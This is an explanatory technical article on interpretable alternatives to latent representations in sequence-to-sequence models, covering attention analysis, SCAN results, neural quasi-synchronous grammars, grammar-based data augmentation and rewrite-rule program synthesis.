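# Interpretable alternatives to latent representations in sequence-to-sequence models

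## Sequence-to-sequence models and why their internal states are hard to read

A sequence-to-sequence model takes a string of symbols and returns another string, possibly of a different length. The best-known use is machine translation, and others include semantic parsing (turning a sentence into a formal query or command) and question answering. Almost all current sequence-to-sequence models are transformers, neural networks that compute with long vectors of numbers. Vectors that carry information between a model's steps but have no stated meaning are called latent representations. Anyone with access to the model can print them, but the printed numbers don't come with an interpretation. Researchers have proposed models that replace some or all latent representations with steps a person can read. These models differ widely in how much of the computation they expose and how much accuracy they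 lose as a result.

### One sentence through the machine

A good English translation of the German sentence "Die längsten Reisen fangen an, wenn es auf den Straßen dunkel wird" is "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." Twelve words become eleven because "fangen an" is just "begin", and "dunkel" ("dark"), which is near the end in German, has to move forward. *SEQ2SEQ-VIS* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) uses this sentence to demonstrate a debugging tool because a neural translation model had left out "dark", producing "The longest journey begins, when it gets to the streets."

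The model is an encoder-decoder that works in five stages. The encoder turns every German word into an embedding, a list of numbers the model learned for that word in training, and then mixes in information from the surrounding words. A second network, the decoder, does the same for the English words produced so far. Attention links the two by taking the dot product of the current decoder vector with each encoder vector, converting the results into weights that add up to one, and averaging the encoder vectors with those weights. The model uses that average and the decoder vector to compute a probability for every word in the English vocabulary. Finally, beam search keeps the few most probable partial translations and extends each by one word at a time until all of them end in a stop symbol.

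The core of this is next-token prediction, a token being a word or a piece of one. For an input $x$, the model gives the output $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

*Sequence-to-Sequence Learning with Latent Neural Grammars* (Kim, 2021) points out that any distribution over strings can be factored word by word, so generating one word at a time doesn't, in principle, limit which distributions a model can represent. But the network then has to represent any structure the task needs, such as which phrase modifies which, implicitly in its hidden layers.

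Strobelt and colleagues checked each stage of the model to find where the missing word was lost. The encoder vector for "dunkel" was close to vectors for the same word in other training sentences, so the encoder seemed to be working. The decoder vectors were close to others that had led to "dark" or "darkness", and attention put a very high weight on "dunkel" at the right step. But at the prediction step, "to" was slightly more probable than "dark", and the beam was too narrow to keep "dark" as an alternative. Forcing the model to output "dark" gave the correct translation. The encoder and decoder checks were indirect because nobody could read the vectors themselves. The tool retrieved the twenty closest vectors from the training data, and the analyst judged what they had in common. In a rule-based translation system, an analyst could have looked for the rule that caused the error.

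The five stages apply to older recurrent networks and to transformers alike. Inside a transformer, every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding. Each layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

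$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here Attn is attention, which moves information between positions; $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention adds its output; and MLP is a small network that works on each position separately. An attention layer has several heads, and each head has its own table of weights, called its attention pattern, for how much one position draws on another.

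The original transformer had an encoder and a decoder. Most language models now keep only the decoder, which can still map an input to an output because one string can hold both. *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), for instance, trains a decoder-only transformer on strings made of a command, a separator and the answer, and penalizes errors only on the answer tokens. The vectors at the command's positions play the role of the encoder's output.

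### What makes the vectors opaque

The coordinates of the residual stream have no labels and would be hard to label, because rotating all the axes and adjusting the weight matrices to match would leave the computation unchanged. The 217th number in the vector therefore means nothing on its own. Coordinates inside the MLP blocks are a little easier to interpret, because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes the choice of axes matter. A single coordinate there (a neuron) could in principle stand for one thing, but many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts.

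The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but when $d$ is large it can hold many more that are nearly perpendicular. If a network uses these directions to store extra features, the features interfere with each other somewhat, and every neuron helps encode many of them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough dimensions for every feature. In both cases, the features cannot be read off one coordinate at a time.

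### Attention patterns and the bracket languages

Attention looks like an exception because each weight is labelled with a word and the word it draws on, and people have often read attention maps as explanations. The German example gives some reason to doubt that reading, because the translation was wrong even though the map was right. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a much stronger reason.

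One study examined Dyck languages, in which brackets of several types must be properly nested, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unclosed bracket, and the standard method is to keep a stack. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that focused on that bracket, which suggested that transformers learn a stack.

Wen and colleagues considered two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. They proved that such a model can predict optimally at every length only if each matched pair of brackets cancels out in the second layer's attention output. Under mild conditions, cancellation is also enough. It is necessary because inserting many matched pairs into a string doesn't change the correct next bracket, but if each pair left some residue, the residues would add up and drown out the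 information about the bracket that is still open.

This condition restricts sums but leaves the attention pattern itself almost unrestricted. Even uniform attention, which puts the same weight on every earlier position, can solve the task, and models with attention fixed this way reached over 99% accuracy.

Standard training does not favour the readable solution either. The team trained small transformers from 40 random starting points per architecture, and all reached at least 97% accuracy. Yet their attention patterns differed from each other nearly as much as random patterns do. The average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test string was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. When the team fixed the first layer by hand, the figure fell to 0.24, though other embeddings or learning rates still led to different patterns.

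The theorems show that a tidy attention map is not sufficient evidence of the algorithm a model uses. However, they concern only methods that examine one component in isolation, and Dyck languages are a toy setting. They do not rule out readable attention patterns or analyses that trace how components act together. To identify the algorithm, an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, so that changing the explained step changes the output as predicted.

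### Inspecting a model or building a readable one

In most transparency research, researchers train an ordinary transformer and then look for features and for circuits, the groups of components that produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe the resulting explanations as often incomplete, resource-intensive and hard to scale to large models. The alternative is to constrain the model from the start so that its steps are readable. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $100,000 to the research organization FAR AI for a more interpretable alternative to the transformer.

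Researchers have tried to build such models for sequence-to-sequence tasks in several ways. Some use grammars that derive the output from a parse of the input, or rewrite rules found by program search. Others use networks that choose a sequence of tree operations, or represent translation as a list of read, write and jump operations. Some work uses transformers that have mostly zero weights or that can be converted into programs, in some cases through RASP, a small language whose operations imitate a transformer's. Other approaches use language models that predict through named concepts, or models that get from question to answer only through written reasoning.

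"Interpretable" means different things across this list, depending on what a person can read. The readable part might be an output trace (a record of the steps behind one particular output), the operations themselves, the intermediate values that pass between them, or the weights. An inspectable step is an intermediate result or operation that a person can read and that the model actually uses to produce its output. A complete account is a readable description that by itself determines the output on every input. An account is partial if the output also depends on latent representations. Even the German-English model offers a partial account, since its attention weights and search tree can be inspected. A complete account can still be hard to understand, because it can be thousands of rules long.

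Interpretable alternatives can also have drawbacks, such as lower accuracy, slower training, a need for extra labelled data or a narrower range of tasks. They can be hard to train because readable steps tend to be discrete (apply this rule, copy that word), while gradient descent, the standard training method, makes small adjustments and needs an error that changes smoothly. A common workaround is a relaxation, in which the model uses a weighted mixture of all the options during training, say 70% "copy" and 30% "delete", and commits to the top one afterwards. However, a model can come to depend on the mixture, and its accuracy then drops when it has to choose a single option.

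### How researchers keep score

Exact-match accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model gets the whole output string right. It is a harsh measure for long outputs. If a model gets each token right 99% of the time, independently, it gets a 48-token output entirely right only about 62% of the time.

A sentence can have many acceptable translations, so researchers score outputs with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 100. BLEU measures the fractions of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in a reference translation, and takes their geometric mean. It lowers the score if the output is too short. The faulty translation above shares 7 of its 10 words with the reference, 4 of its 9 pairs, 1 of its 8 triples and none of its 7 four-word sequences, so its geometric mean is zero. This is why researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set and not sentence by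 sentence. BLEU also gives no special weight to the word that carried the meaning.

Researchers usually evaluate language models by pretraining loss, the average error in predicting the next token. A loss of 3.0 in natural-log units corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% on the correct token.

### SCAN

Many of the readable models share one test. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 simple English commands with their action sequences. "Jump opposite left and walk thrice", for example, becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. A small grammar generates all the commands from 13 words, so a complete account of the task exists. SCAN tests compositional generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of parts that were each seen in training, and four ways of splitting the data recur:

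- **Random:** 80% of the commands for training, the rest for testing.
- **New verb:** training includes "jump" only on its own, and the test asks for "jump twice", "jump around left" and so on.
- **"Around right":** both words occur in training, but never together. This kind of split came a year later, as *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts, to test rearrangements of familiar words.
- **Length:** training covers outputs of up to 22 actions, and the test runs from 24 to 48.

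Only the random split is easy, and recurrent networks scored 99.8% on it in the original paper. In 2021, Kim used as a baseline the transformer scores from *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (Furrer, van Zee and colleagues, 2020), which also fine-tuned T5, a family of pretrained transformers. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) fine-tuned two language models from 2024 and then trained them further with rewards for correct outputs.

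| Model (exact match, %) | New verb | "Around right" | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no pretraining | 1.0 | 53.3 | 0.0 | Furrer and colleagues |
| T5-base | 99.5 | 33.2 | 14.4 | Furrer and colleagues |
| T5-11B | 98.3 | 49.2 | 2.0 | Furrer and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | – | – | 11.9 | Fu and Liu |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with rewards | – | – | 23.4 | Fu and Liu |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned | – | – | 18.4 | Fu and Liu |
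| Qwen-2.5-7B, with rewards | – | – | 22.7 | Fu and Liu |

The 1.0% figure is out of date. Pretraining nearly solves the new-verb split, probably because it places similar verbs close together in the vector space, so the model can treat "jump" like "walk". Pretraining has not solved the length split, where the largest T5 did worse than the base version. But that split tests more than length. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) reports that about 80% of its test items contain a pattern ("around left thrice" and its variants) that never occurs in training.

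Language models can do the task despite the low length scores. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) had a GPT-3 model break each command into shorter ones and solve those in order. It scored 99.7% on the length split without further training, compared with 16.7% under ordinary prompting. The examples in their prompts covered the meaning of every SCAN word, so this tests applying rules more than discovering them.

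Specialized models have reached 100% on all four splits, so a perfect SCAN score is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a comparison by Furrer and colleagues, one specialized model scored 98.8% on the new-verb split but only 7.1% on CFQ, a harder test in which models write database queries. The plain transformer scored 17.8% on CFQ. General-purpose models have made large gains on CFQ, with T5-11B reaching 40.9% and Fu and Liu's fine-tuned Llama averaging 81.1%.

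High accuracy also does not show that a model has learned the rules. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues, 2026) examined a transformer trained to pick up a new miniature grammar from 14 examples. The model scored 95.2% on the standard benchmark, but within its training range, accuracy fell from 98.4% on two-token inputs to 64.5% on eight-token inputs. At nine tokens it was 16.3%. The model could also answer both halves of a two-rule chain correctly but fail on the whole chain. Willkomm and colleagues consider an explicit grammar recovered from the model's internal computations to be the strongest evidence of rule learning, but they did not try to recover one. This step is unnecessary for a model that produces its output by applying an explicit grammar.

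## Grammars that derive the output from a parse of the input

A context-free grammar builds a sentence by rewriting symbols. The rule VP → VB NP, for example, rewrites a verb phrase as a verb and a noun phrase, and other rules rewrite those until only words remain. Each rule in a synchronous grammar has two right-hand sides, one for each language, so the grammar builds a sentence in both languages at once. Petty, Goe and Linzen (2026), in *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction*, give a five-rule example that translates "I open the box" into the Japanese "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". Its rule VP → ⟨VB NP, NP VB⟩ puts the verb before the object in English and after it in Japanese.

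Such rules are easy to read, but they require both sentences to have trees of the same shape, and the trees of real translations often differ. A quasi-synchronous grammar, which David Smith and Jason Eisner introduced in 2006, removes this requirement. The system parses the input into a tree and then builds a separate output tree, in which every node points to the input node it came from. Kim's 2021 model is a quasi-synchronous grammar in which neural networks set the probabilities of the rules.

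### Three types of rule

Every rule in Kim's grammar has one of these forms:

$$S \to A[\alpha_i], \qquad A[\alpha_i] \to B[\alpha_j]\,C[\alpha_k], \qquad D[\alpha_i] \to w.$$

Here $S$ is the start symbol, $w$ is an output word, and each $\alpha$ is a node of the input tree, representing a word or phrase of the input. The first form links the whole output to an input node. The second splits a stretch of output into two parts and assigns an input node to each. The third produces an output word. $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ stand for symbols from a small numbered set. These symbols have no preset meaning, and the model learns how to use them during training.

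In principle, a symbol could point to any set of input nodes, but the number of sets grows exponentially with sentence length, so Kim let each symbol point to exactly one node. For SCAN, Kim also required the top of the output tree to point to the whole command. Symbols that produce words could point only to single words, and all other symbols only to phrases. When a rule divides a stretch of output, each part had to point to the parent's phrase or to something inside it. Kim found these restrictions crucial on the splits that test new combinations.

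### "Jump twice after walk", rule by rule

The correct output for this command is WALK JUMP JUMP. Suppose the parser has grouped the words as (jump twice) (after walk). The rules then allow this derivation, where N₀ and N₁ are phrase symbols and P is the symbol that writes words:

| Step | Rule | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | S → N₀[jump twice after walk] | N₀[jump twice after walk] |
| 2 | N₀[jump twice after walk] → P[walk] N₁[jump twice] | P[walk] N₁[jump twice] |
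| 3 | P[walk] → WALK | WALK N₁[jump twice] |
| 4 | N₁[jump twice] → P[jump] P[jump] | WALK P[jump] P[jump] |
| 5 | P[jump] → JUMP | WALK JUMP P[jump] |
| 6 | P[jump] → JUMP | WALK JUMP JUMP |

Every part of the output comes from a phrase in the input. WALK comes from "walk", JUMP JUMP from "jump twice", and each single JUMP from "jump". Inspecting these steps shows how the model produced each word, because it has no other way to produce one.

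"Thrice" takes one more step because a rule can only split a stretch of output in two. For "walk thrice", one symbol can produce a single WALK and pass the same phrase to a second symbol, which produces the other two. Kim found that the trained model did something similar, using two symbols in different roles for the same "thrice" phrase.

No output word comes from "twice" or "after". They affect the output only by making some rules more probable than others. Step 2 puts "walk" first because the model gave that rule a high probability, and the derivation doesn't show why.

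### How the model scores its rules

Those probabilities come from vectors. Each pairing of a symbol with an input node has the vector $\mathbf{e}_{A[\alpha]} = \mathbf{u}_A + \mathbf{h}_\alpha$. The first term is a learned vector for the symbol. The second comes from a TreeLSTM, a recurrent network that works up the input tree and computes each phrase's vector from the vectors of its parts. The probability of a dividing rule is then

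$$p(\text{rule}) \propto \exp(\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b} + \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{c}),$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the parent's vector and $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the vectors of the two parts, after each has passed through a small neural network of its own. Earlier quasi-synchronous grammars relied on features that researchers designed by hand. Some way of sharing information between rules is necessary, because a particular input phrase may occur only once in the training data. With vectors, what the model learns about "walk twice" can carry over to "look twice".

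So a person can read the derivation that Kim's model used to produce an output, but the reason the model preferred that derivation is in latent representations. These representations are still more restricted than a transformer's. The vector for "jump twice" depends only on those two words. The rest of the command can affect how the model expands the phrase only through the choice of one of ten phrase symbols, here N₁.

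### Training without example trees

The training data are pairs of strings, with no trees. Kim's parser is a second grammar, with its own neural rule probabilities, that learns alongside the first. For an input $x$ it assigns a probability $p(s \mid x)$ to every binary tree $s$. If $t$ stands for an output tree, the quantity to maximize is

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_{s} \sum_{t} p(t \mid s)\, p(s \mid x).$$

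The inner sum runs over all output trees that spell out $y$. The inside algorithm computes it exactly by working out the probability of each short stretch of output and combining these into longer ones, so it never has to list the trees. No comparable shortcut covers both sums, because the two trees can have different shapes. Kim therefore maximized a lower bound, which holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms:

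$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p(s \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid s)\big].$$

In practice, the program samples one input tree $s'$ and computes how probable it makes the correct output. Ordinary gradients improve the output grammar, but they can't pass through a sampled tree to the parser, so the parser learns by trial and error. If $s'$ makes the correct output more probable than the parser's current most probable tree does, training raises the probability of $s'$; otherwise, training lowers it. Kim also had to train the parser to model the input sentences.

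The bound is tight only when conditioning on the output would not change the parser's distribution over input trees. Maximizing it therefore favours parses that the model can predict from the input alone, as it must on new sentences. The method also doesn't need a relaxation, because it adds up the probabilities of separate trees instead of blending the trees.

To produce an output, the model starts with the parser's most probable tree for the input. Finding the most probable output string given this tree is NP-hard, because many output trees can yield the same string and the string's probability is the sum of theirs. Kim instead sampled output trees (10 for SCAN, 1,000 for the other tasks), rescored their strings and kept the one with the highest probability per word.

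### Why long sentences are so expensive

For an input of length $S$ and an output of length $T$, the inside algorithm considers every start, end and dividing point of a stretch of output, which gives about $T^3$ combinations. For each of these, it considers every choice of input node for the parent and the two parts, which gives about $S^3$ more. If the grammar has $|\mathcal{N}|$ phrase symbols and $|\mathcal{P}|$ word symbols, the total work is proportional to

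$$|\mathcal{N}|\,(|\mathcal{N}|+|\mathcal{P}|)^2\, S^3 T^3.$$

With 10 words on each side, $S^3T^3$ is one million. With 20 it is 64 million, and with 40 about 4.1 billion. Doubling both lengths multiplies the work by $2^3 \times 2^3 = 64$, compared with about 4 for a transformer's attention. Kim's translation grammar had 14 symbols of each kind, which adds a factor of $14 \times 28^2 = 10{,}976$. That makes roughly 700 billion combinations for one pair of 20-word sentences, before any restrictions on the rules.

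Graphics processors do much of this in parallel, so the measured times rise more slowly at first. In *Improving Grammar-based Sequence-to-Sequence Modeling with Decomposition and Constraints*, Lou and Tu (2023) timed their own version of Kim's grammar on 1,000 random sentence pairs. One pass through the data took 26 seconds at length 10 and 341 seconds at length 20. At length 40, the model ran out of memory on a single pair. Kim also ran out of memory on realistic translation data, even after spreading one example over four 32-gigabyte processors.

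### Strong on SCAN, weak on translation

Kim's grammar scored 96.9% on SCAN's random split, 96.8% on the new-verb split, 98.7% on "around right" and 95.7% on the length split. It scored far higher than the plain transformer on the last three. Some specialized models reach 100%, but Kim notes that many of them use knowledge specific to SCAN.

The scores probably overstate the model's performance somewhat. Training was unstable, and Kim had to try four to six random starting points to get good results. SCAN has no official validation set, so Kim used the random split's test set to decide when to stop training on the other three splits. That set is a random sample of all commands, so it includes the kinds of command those splits are supposed to hold out. The grammar also can't produce a one-word output, so Kim changed the example "jump" → JUMP to "jump jump" → JUMP JUMP.

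Kim next tried three rewriting tasks on English newspaper sentences, each with 696 to 2,808 examples. The tasks mostly require moving phrases, so Kim added a symbol that copies a whole input phrase. The grammar scored 66.2 BLEU at turning active sentences into passive ones, compared with 59.8 for a recurrent network that could copy single words. Its lead was larger at rewriting sentences to emphasize an adjective (31.6 to 11.9) or a verb (31.9 to 21.4). However, Kim observed that the grammar's sentences were often ungrammatical, which BLEU doesn't capture well.

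The last test was English-French translation with 6,073 short training pairs. It included Lake and Baroni's check using an invented word. The training set contained "i am daxy" → "je suis daxiste" 1,000 times, and the model then had to translate eight new sentences such as "he is daxy" and "i am not daxy".

| Model | BLEU | "Daxy" sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 25.1 | 1 of 8 |
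| Transformer, carefully tuned | 30.4 | 8 of 8 |
| CGPS, a specialized model that does well on SCAN | 19.2 | 8 of 8 |
| Kim's grammar | 23.5 | 8 of 8 |
| Kim's grammar with contextual word vectors | 26.8 | 6 of 8 |

The transformer won on BLEU by a wide margin and also got every "daxy" sentence right, so on this data the grammar had no advantage in generalization to set against its lower score. The grammar also mistranslated "i m not a cat", although the training data contained several sentences of the same form. (So did the other models.)

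Kim had hoped to show that researchers were wrong to neglect grammars, but concluded: "Disappointingly, this seems not to be the case." On translation, Kim wrote, the approach was "thoroughly steamrolled by a well-tuned Transformer". Kim lists other limitations of these models besides the computation they require: they are sensitive to training settings and poorly suited to tasks whose inputs and outputs aren't naturally trees. Kim still thought they might be useful where people need to inspect and control the output, or as a source of training data for neural models.

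### Fixing an error by hand

One result supports the first of those uses. Kim examined derivations on SCAN and noticed that the model sometimes handled "x and y" or "x after y" by aligning both halves of the output with the same phrase. For "jump twice and walk", this would produce JUMP JUMP JUMP JUMP. Kim banned such splits at the top of the tree during generation, which raised accuracy by 1 to 2% across the board without retraining.

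This is good evidence that the derivations are faithful, since changing a step changed the outputs in the expected way. Kim's ban also removed a whole class of errors, whereas the repair of the German translation in the previous section forced one word in one sentence. The gain was small, though, and SCAN is an easy case because anyone can see that "x and y" should never become "x x". It's less clear which rules a person would ban in a translation grammar, particularly as the induced trees can be odd. In one example, the parser treated "as tall as" as a phrase, but the grammar still translated the sentence correctly.

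### Contextual vectors

For the last row of the translation table, Kim ran a recurrent network over the whole sentence in both directions before the TreeLSTM, so that each word's vector also reflected the words around it. BLEU rose from 23.5 to 26.8, probably because translation often depends on context. For instance, the French for "a" is "un" or "une" depending on the noun that follows.

But the model now got two of the eight "daxy" sentences wrong, and Kim reports that this variant also does poorly on SCAN's compositional splits. This is probably because the vector for a familiar word changes when its neighbours are new, so the rules the model has learned for that word apply less reliably.

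Contextual vectors also make the alignments less informative. In the original model, when a stretch of output is aligned to a phrase, the words of that phrase and one symbol determine how the model expands it. With contextual vectors, information from anywhere in the sentence can influence the result, but the derivation still shows an alignment only to that phrase, so it leaves out more of what affected the output. Kim's rewriting models had this weakness too, since they all used contextual vectors.

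### Cheaper grammars

Much of the computation comes from the dividing rules, each of which involves three symbols and three input nodes. Lou and Tu split these rules into smaller pieces joined by an extra hidden symbol. Their fastest version, which chooses the two parts separately, took 40 seconds per pass at length 20, compared with 341 for the original, and 83 seconds at length 40. But it never handles the three nodes together, so it can't require both parts to point inside the parent's phrase. It scored only 9.0% on SCAN's random split.

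A second version keeps the three nodes together and separates only the symbols. It took 111 seconds at length 20 and about 2,100 at length 40. With the restriction on trees restored, its best scores from twenty runs were between 91.7% and 97.1% on the random, new-verb and length splits and 97.6% on "around right". The restriction therefore seems to account for much of the accuracy on SCAN, but it also makes the grammar slow.

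Lou and Tu also got better translations on Kim's English-French data. Their reimplementation of the original grammar reached 31.9 BLEU, compared with 30.4 for Kim's transformer, but they did not retrain a transformer for comparison. They trained the grammar longer and limited how many output nodes could point to the same input node, because many had been pointing to some input nodes and none to others. Their baseline was Kim's contextual variant, and they report no "daxy" results, so the improvement may have come with the same loss of generalization and clarity. They also say that even their more efficient grammars need much more computation than ordinary neural models, partly because real data can require hundreds or thousands of samples per sentence.

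### Leaving the phrases to a neural model

Another way to reduce computation is to use a grammar only for the overall structure. *Hierarchical Phrase-based Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Wang, Titov, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system. Given "The dog was given a treat", its parser can split the sentence into four phrases and rearrange them into German order, "The dog / was / a treat / given". A neural model then translates each phrase, producing "Dem Hund wurde ein Leckerli gegeben". Sampling trees during training makes computation grow with the third power of sentence length instead of the seventh, so doubling the length multiplies the computation by 8.

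The system did well with little data. Trained on 1,000 German-English pairs, it scored 29.0 BLEU, compared with 25.7 for the same pretrained neural model without the grammar. On Cherokee-English it scored 13.6, compared with 9.1 without the grammar, although an older phrase-based statistical system had reached 14.5. The benefit shrank when training started from a stronger model, already pretrained on translations between many languages. The full system then did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of four languages and worse for the other two.

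Users can add rules without retraining. Wang and colleagues added a rule that translates the idiom "schließt den Kreis" as "is coming full circle", which changed the output from "The euro crisis closes the loop" to "The European crisis is coming full circle". But a person can read only the phrase boundaries, their order and the phrase translations, not how the system produces each translation. The neural model also uses the entire sentence to translate each phrase, which makes the alignments less clear, as in Kim's contextual variant. Wang and colleagues say their system is less interpretable than classic grammars.

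### Falling back on a neural model

A year before Kim's paper, *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (Shaw, Chang and colleagues, 2020) combined a grammar with T5 in a simpler way. Its system, NQG-T5, uses the grammar's answer if the grammar can parse the input, and T5's answer otherwise.

The rules are more readable than Kim's because they contain the actual words. The rule for "after" is NT → ⟨NT₁ after NT₂, NT₂ NT₁⟩, where NT is the grammar's only nonterminal. This rule shows that "after" swaps the two parts, whereas in Kim's derivation that information is in the vectors. To find such rules, the program starts with one rule for each training example, which reproduces the data perfectly but does not generalize. It then repeatedly looks for a more general rule that makes others unnecessary, and stops when it can no longer shorten the combined description of the grammar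 and the data.

Even these rules leave some inputs ambiguous. "Walk after jump thrice" should mean jumping three times and then walking, but the rules also allow it to mean doing "walk after jump" three times. A neural network selects the reading, so the rules again only partly explain the output.

Shaw and colleagues measured how often the grammar produced an answer and how often that answer was right. GeoQuery consists of human-written questions about US geography, and Spider requires translating questions into SQL, a database language. The T5 model is the base version.

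| Test (%) | Grammar answers | Correct when it answers | T5 alone | Grammar with T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 100 | 100 | 14.4 | 100 |
| GeoQuery, standard split | 80.2 | 95.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| GeoQuery, length split | 43.3 | 86.4 | 39.1 | 52.2 |
| Spider, random split | 1.5 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 81.8 |

When the grammar produces an answer, it is usually correct, and the user always knows whether an answer came from readable rules. But the share of inputs the grammar covers drops quickly outside SCAN. It requires exact word matches, so it can fail on unfamiliar phrasing, and it has trouble with SQL because the translation of one phrase is often spread over several clauses. On Spider, almost all of NQG-T5's answers therefore come from T5.

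### Grammars that write training data

In *Improving Compositional Generalization with Latent Structure and Data Augmentation*, Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2021) took up the other use Kim had suggested. Their program induced a grammar in a similar way and sampled 100,000 new input-output pairs from it. They fine-tuned T5 on these pairs together with the original data. For SCAN, the program found a clean grammar of 20 rules.

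Training on examples generated by the grammar raised T5's accuracy from 14.4% to 99.2% on SCAN's length split. On GeoQuery's length split, accuracy rose from 41.8% to 67.8%, compared with 53.9% for NQG-T5. Some of the gain came on questions the grammar couldn't parse, where accuracy rose from 35.4% to 61.3%. A fallback system can't improve on those questions because it passes them to T5. T5 seems to have learned something more general than the rules that produced the examples.

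The final model, however, is an ordinary T5. People can read the grammar and the examples, but the model doesn't use the grammar to produce an answer, so the grammar doesn't explain any particular output. When used as a parser, though, the 20-rule grammar comes close to a complete account of SCAN. Qiu and colleagues replaced the neural scoring of NQG-T5 with a table of the probability of each rule in each context, and anyone could in principle work out the preferred derivation from the rules and the table.

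A simpler version of the idea has been less successful. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (Katrapati and Shrivastava, 2025) rewrote SCAN using automatically extracted templates with slots. A small transformer trained on the rewritten data reached 47.8% on the new-verb split and only about 20% on the "around right" split.

### Grammars and large language models

Transformers may already do something like this parsing internally. *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who trained probes to read information from a transformer's vectors. They found that the model simulates a procedure that records which grammar symbol covers which stretch of text, much as the inside algorithm does. If so, the transformer differs from Kim's model partly because researchers had to reconstruct from its vectors what a grammar-based model computes explicitly.

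A language model can also take a readable grammar as part of its prompt. Petty and colleagues generated pairs of artificial languages, gave GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 models the full synchronous grammar, and asked them to translate sentences. GPT-5 was nearly perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules a human language might need, and also dropped on sentences of more than 20 words. Both model families date from 2025, so newer models may handle larger grammars.

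Supplying the rules doesn't guarantee that a model will use them. In *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025), a standard transformer that received SCAN's rule templates along with each command improved only slightly on the length split and got worse on others. GPT-5 handled changes in word order well, but it often chose the wrong word from the target vocabulary or left a word untranslated, even though the correct translation was in the prompt. A conventional parser running the same grammar would look the words up. When the target language used Hebrew script with vowel marks, GPT-5 got no sentences right.

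## Rewrite rules found by program search

In most of the grammars above, a neural network still chooses between competing rules each time the model produces an output. Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, can remove the network from that stage. In *Learning Compositional Rules via Neural Program Synthesis*, Nye, Solar-Lezama and colleagues (2020) trained a network to read a set of input-output pairs and write a short program, made up of rewrite rules, that reproduces them. An ordinary interpreter runs each candidate program on the examples, and the system tries another if any output is wrong. A program that passes handles new inputs without the network.

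### Eight rules for a made-up language

MiniSCAN is a small relative of SCAN that Lake, Tal Linzen and Baroni designed in 2019 for human volunteers. It gives 14 commands in invented words, each with its answer as a row of coloured circles, and then asks for the answers to 10 new commands. Nye and colleagues show a program that solves it. In the version below, u and v each stand for one word, and x and y for strings of any length:

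| | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dax → RED | |
| 2 | lug → BLUE | |
| 3 | zup → YELLOW | |
| 4 | wif → GREEN | |
| 5 | u fep → [u] [u] [u] | Do the word three times |
| 6 | x kiki y → [y] [x] | Swap the two sides |
| 7 | u blicket v → [u] [v] [u] | Put the second word between two copies of the first |
| 8 | u x → [u] [x] | Do the first word, then the rest |

The interpreter goes down the list and applies the first rule whose left side matches the whole input. It then starts again from the top for each bracketed part. Take the unseen command "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep":

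1. Rule 5 doesn't match, because it allows only one word before "fep". Rule 6 does, and gives [dax fep] [zup blicket wif].
2. Rule 5 turns "dax fep" into [dax] [dax] [dax], which rule 1 turns into RED RED RED.
3. Rule 7 turns "zup blicket wif" into [zup] [wif] [zup], which becomes YELLOW GREEN YELLOW.

The output is RED RED RED YELLOW GREEN YELLOW. The order of the rules matters because, if rule 8 came first, the interpreter would split off "zup" and get stuck on a remainder that starts with "blicket". Ordering also resolves ambiguities like the one in "walk after jump thrice", for which Shaw and colleagues' grammar needed a neural network. If the "after" rule comes before the "thrice" rule, only the jump is repeated.

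### An opaque author and a readable program

The network that generates the program is as hard to interpret as any other neural network. One part turns each example into a vector, and another generates the program token by token while attending to those vectors. Nobody can tell from the vectors why the network produced a rule that "kiki" swaps its two sides.

But once the system has chosen a program, the network has no influence on the output. The eight rules determine what happens on every input, including inputs that no rule can handle, so they are a complete account of the model at run time. They are also faithful by construction, so no experiment is needed to confirm that deleting one [u] from rule 5 would make "fep" mean "twice" in every command.

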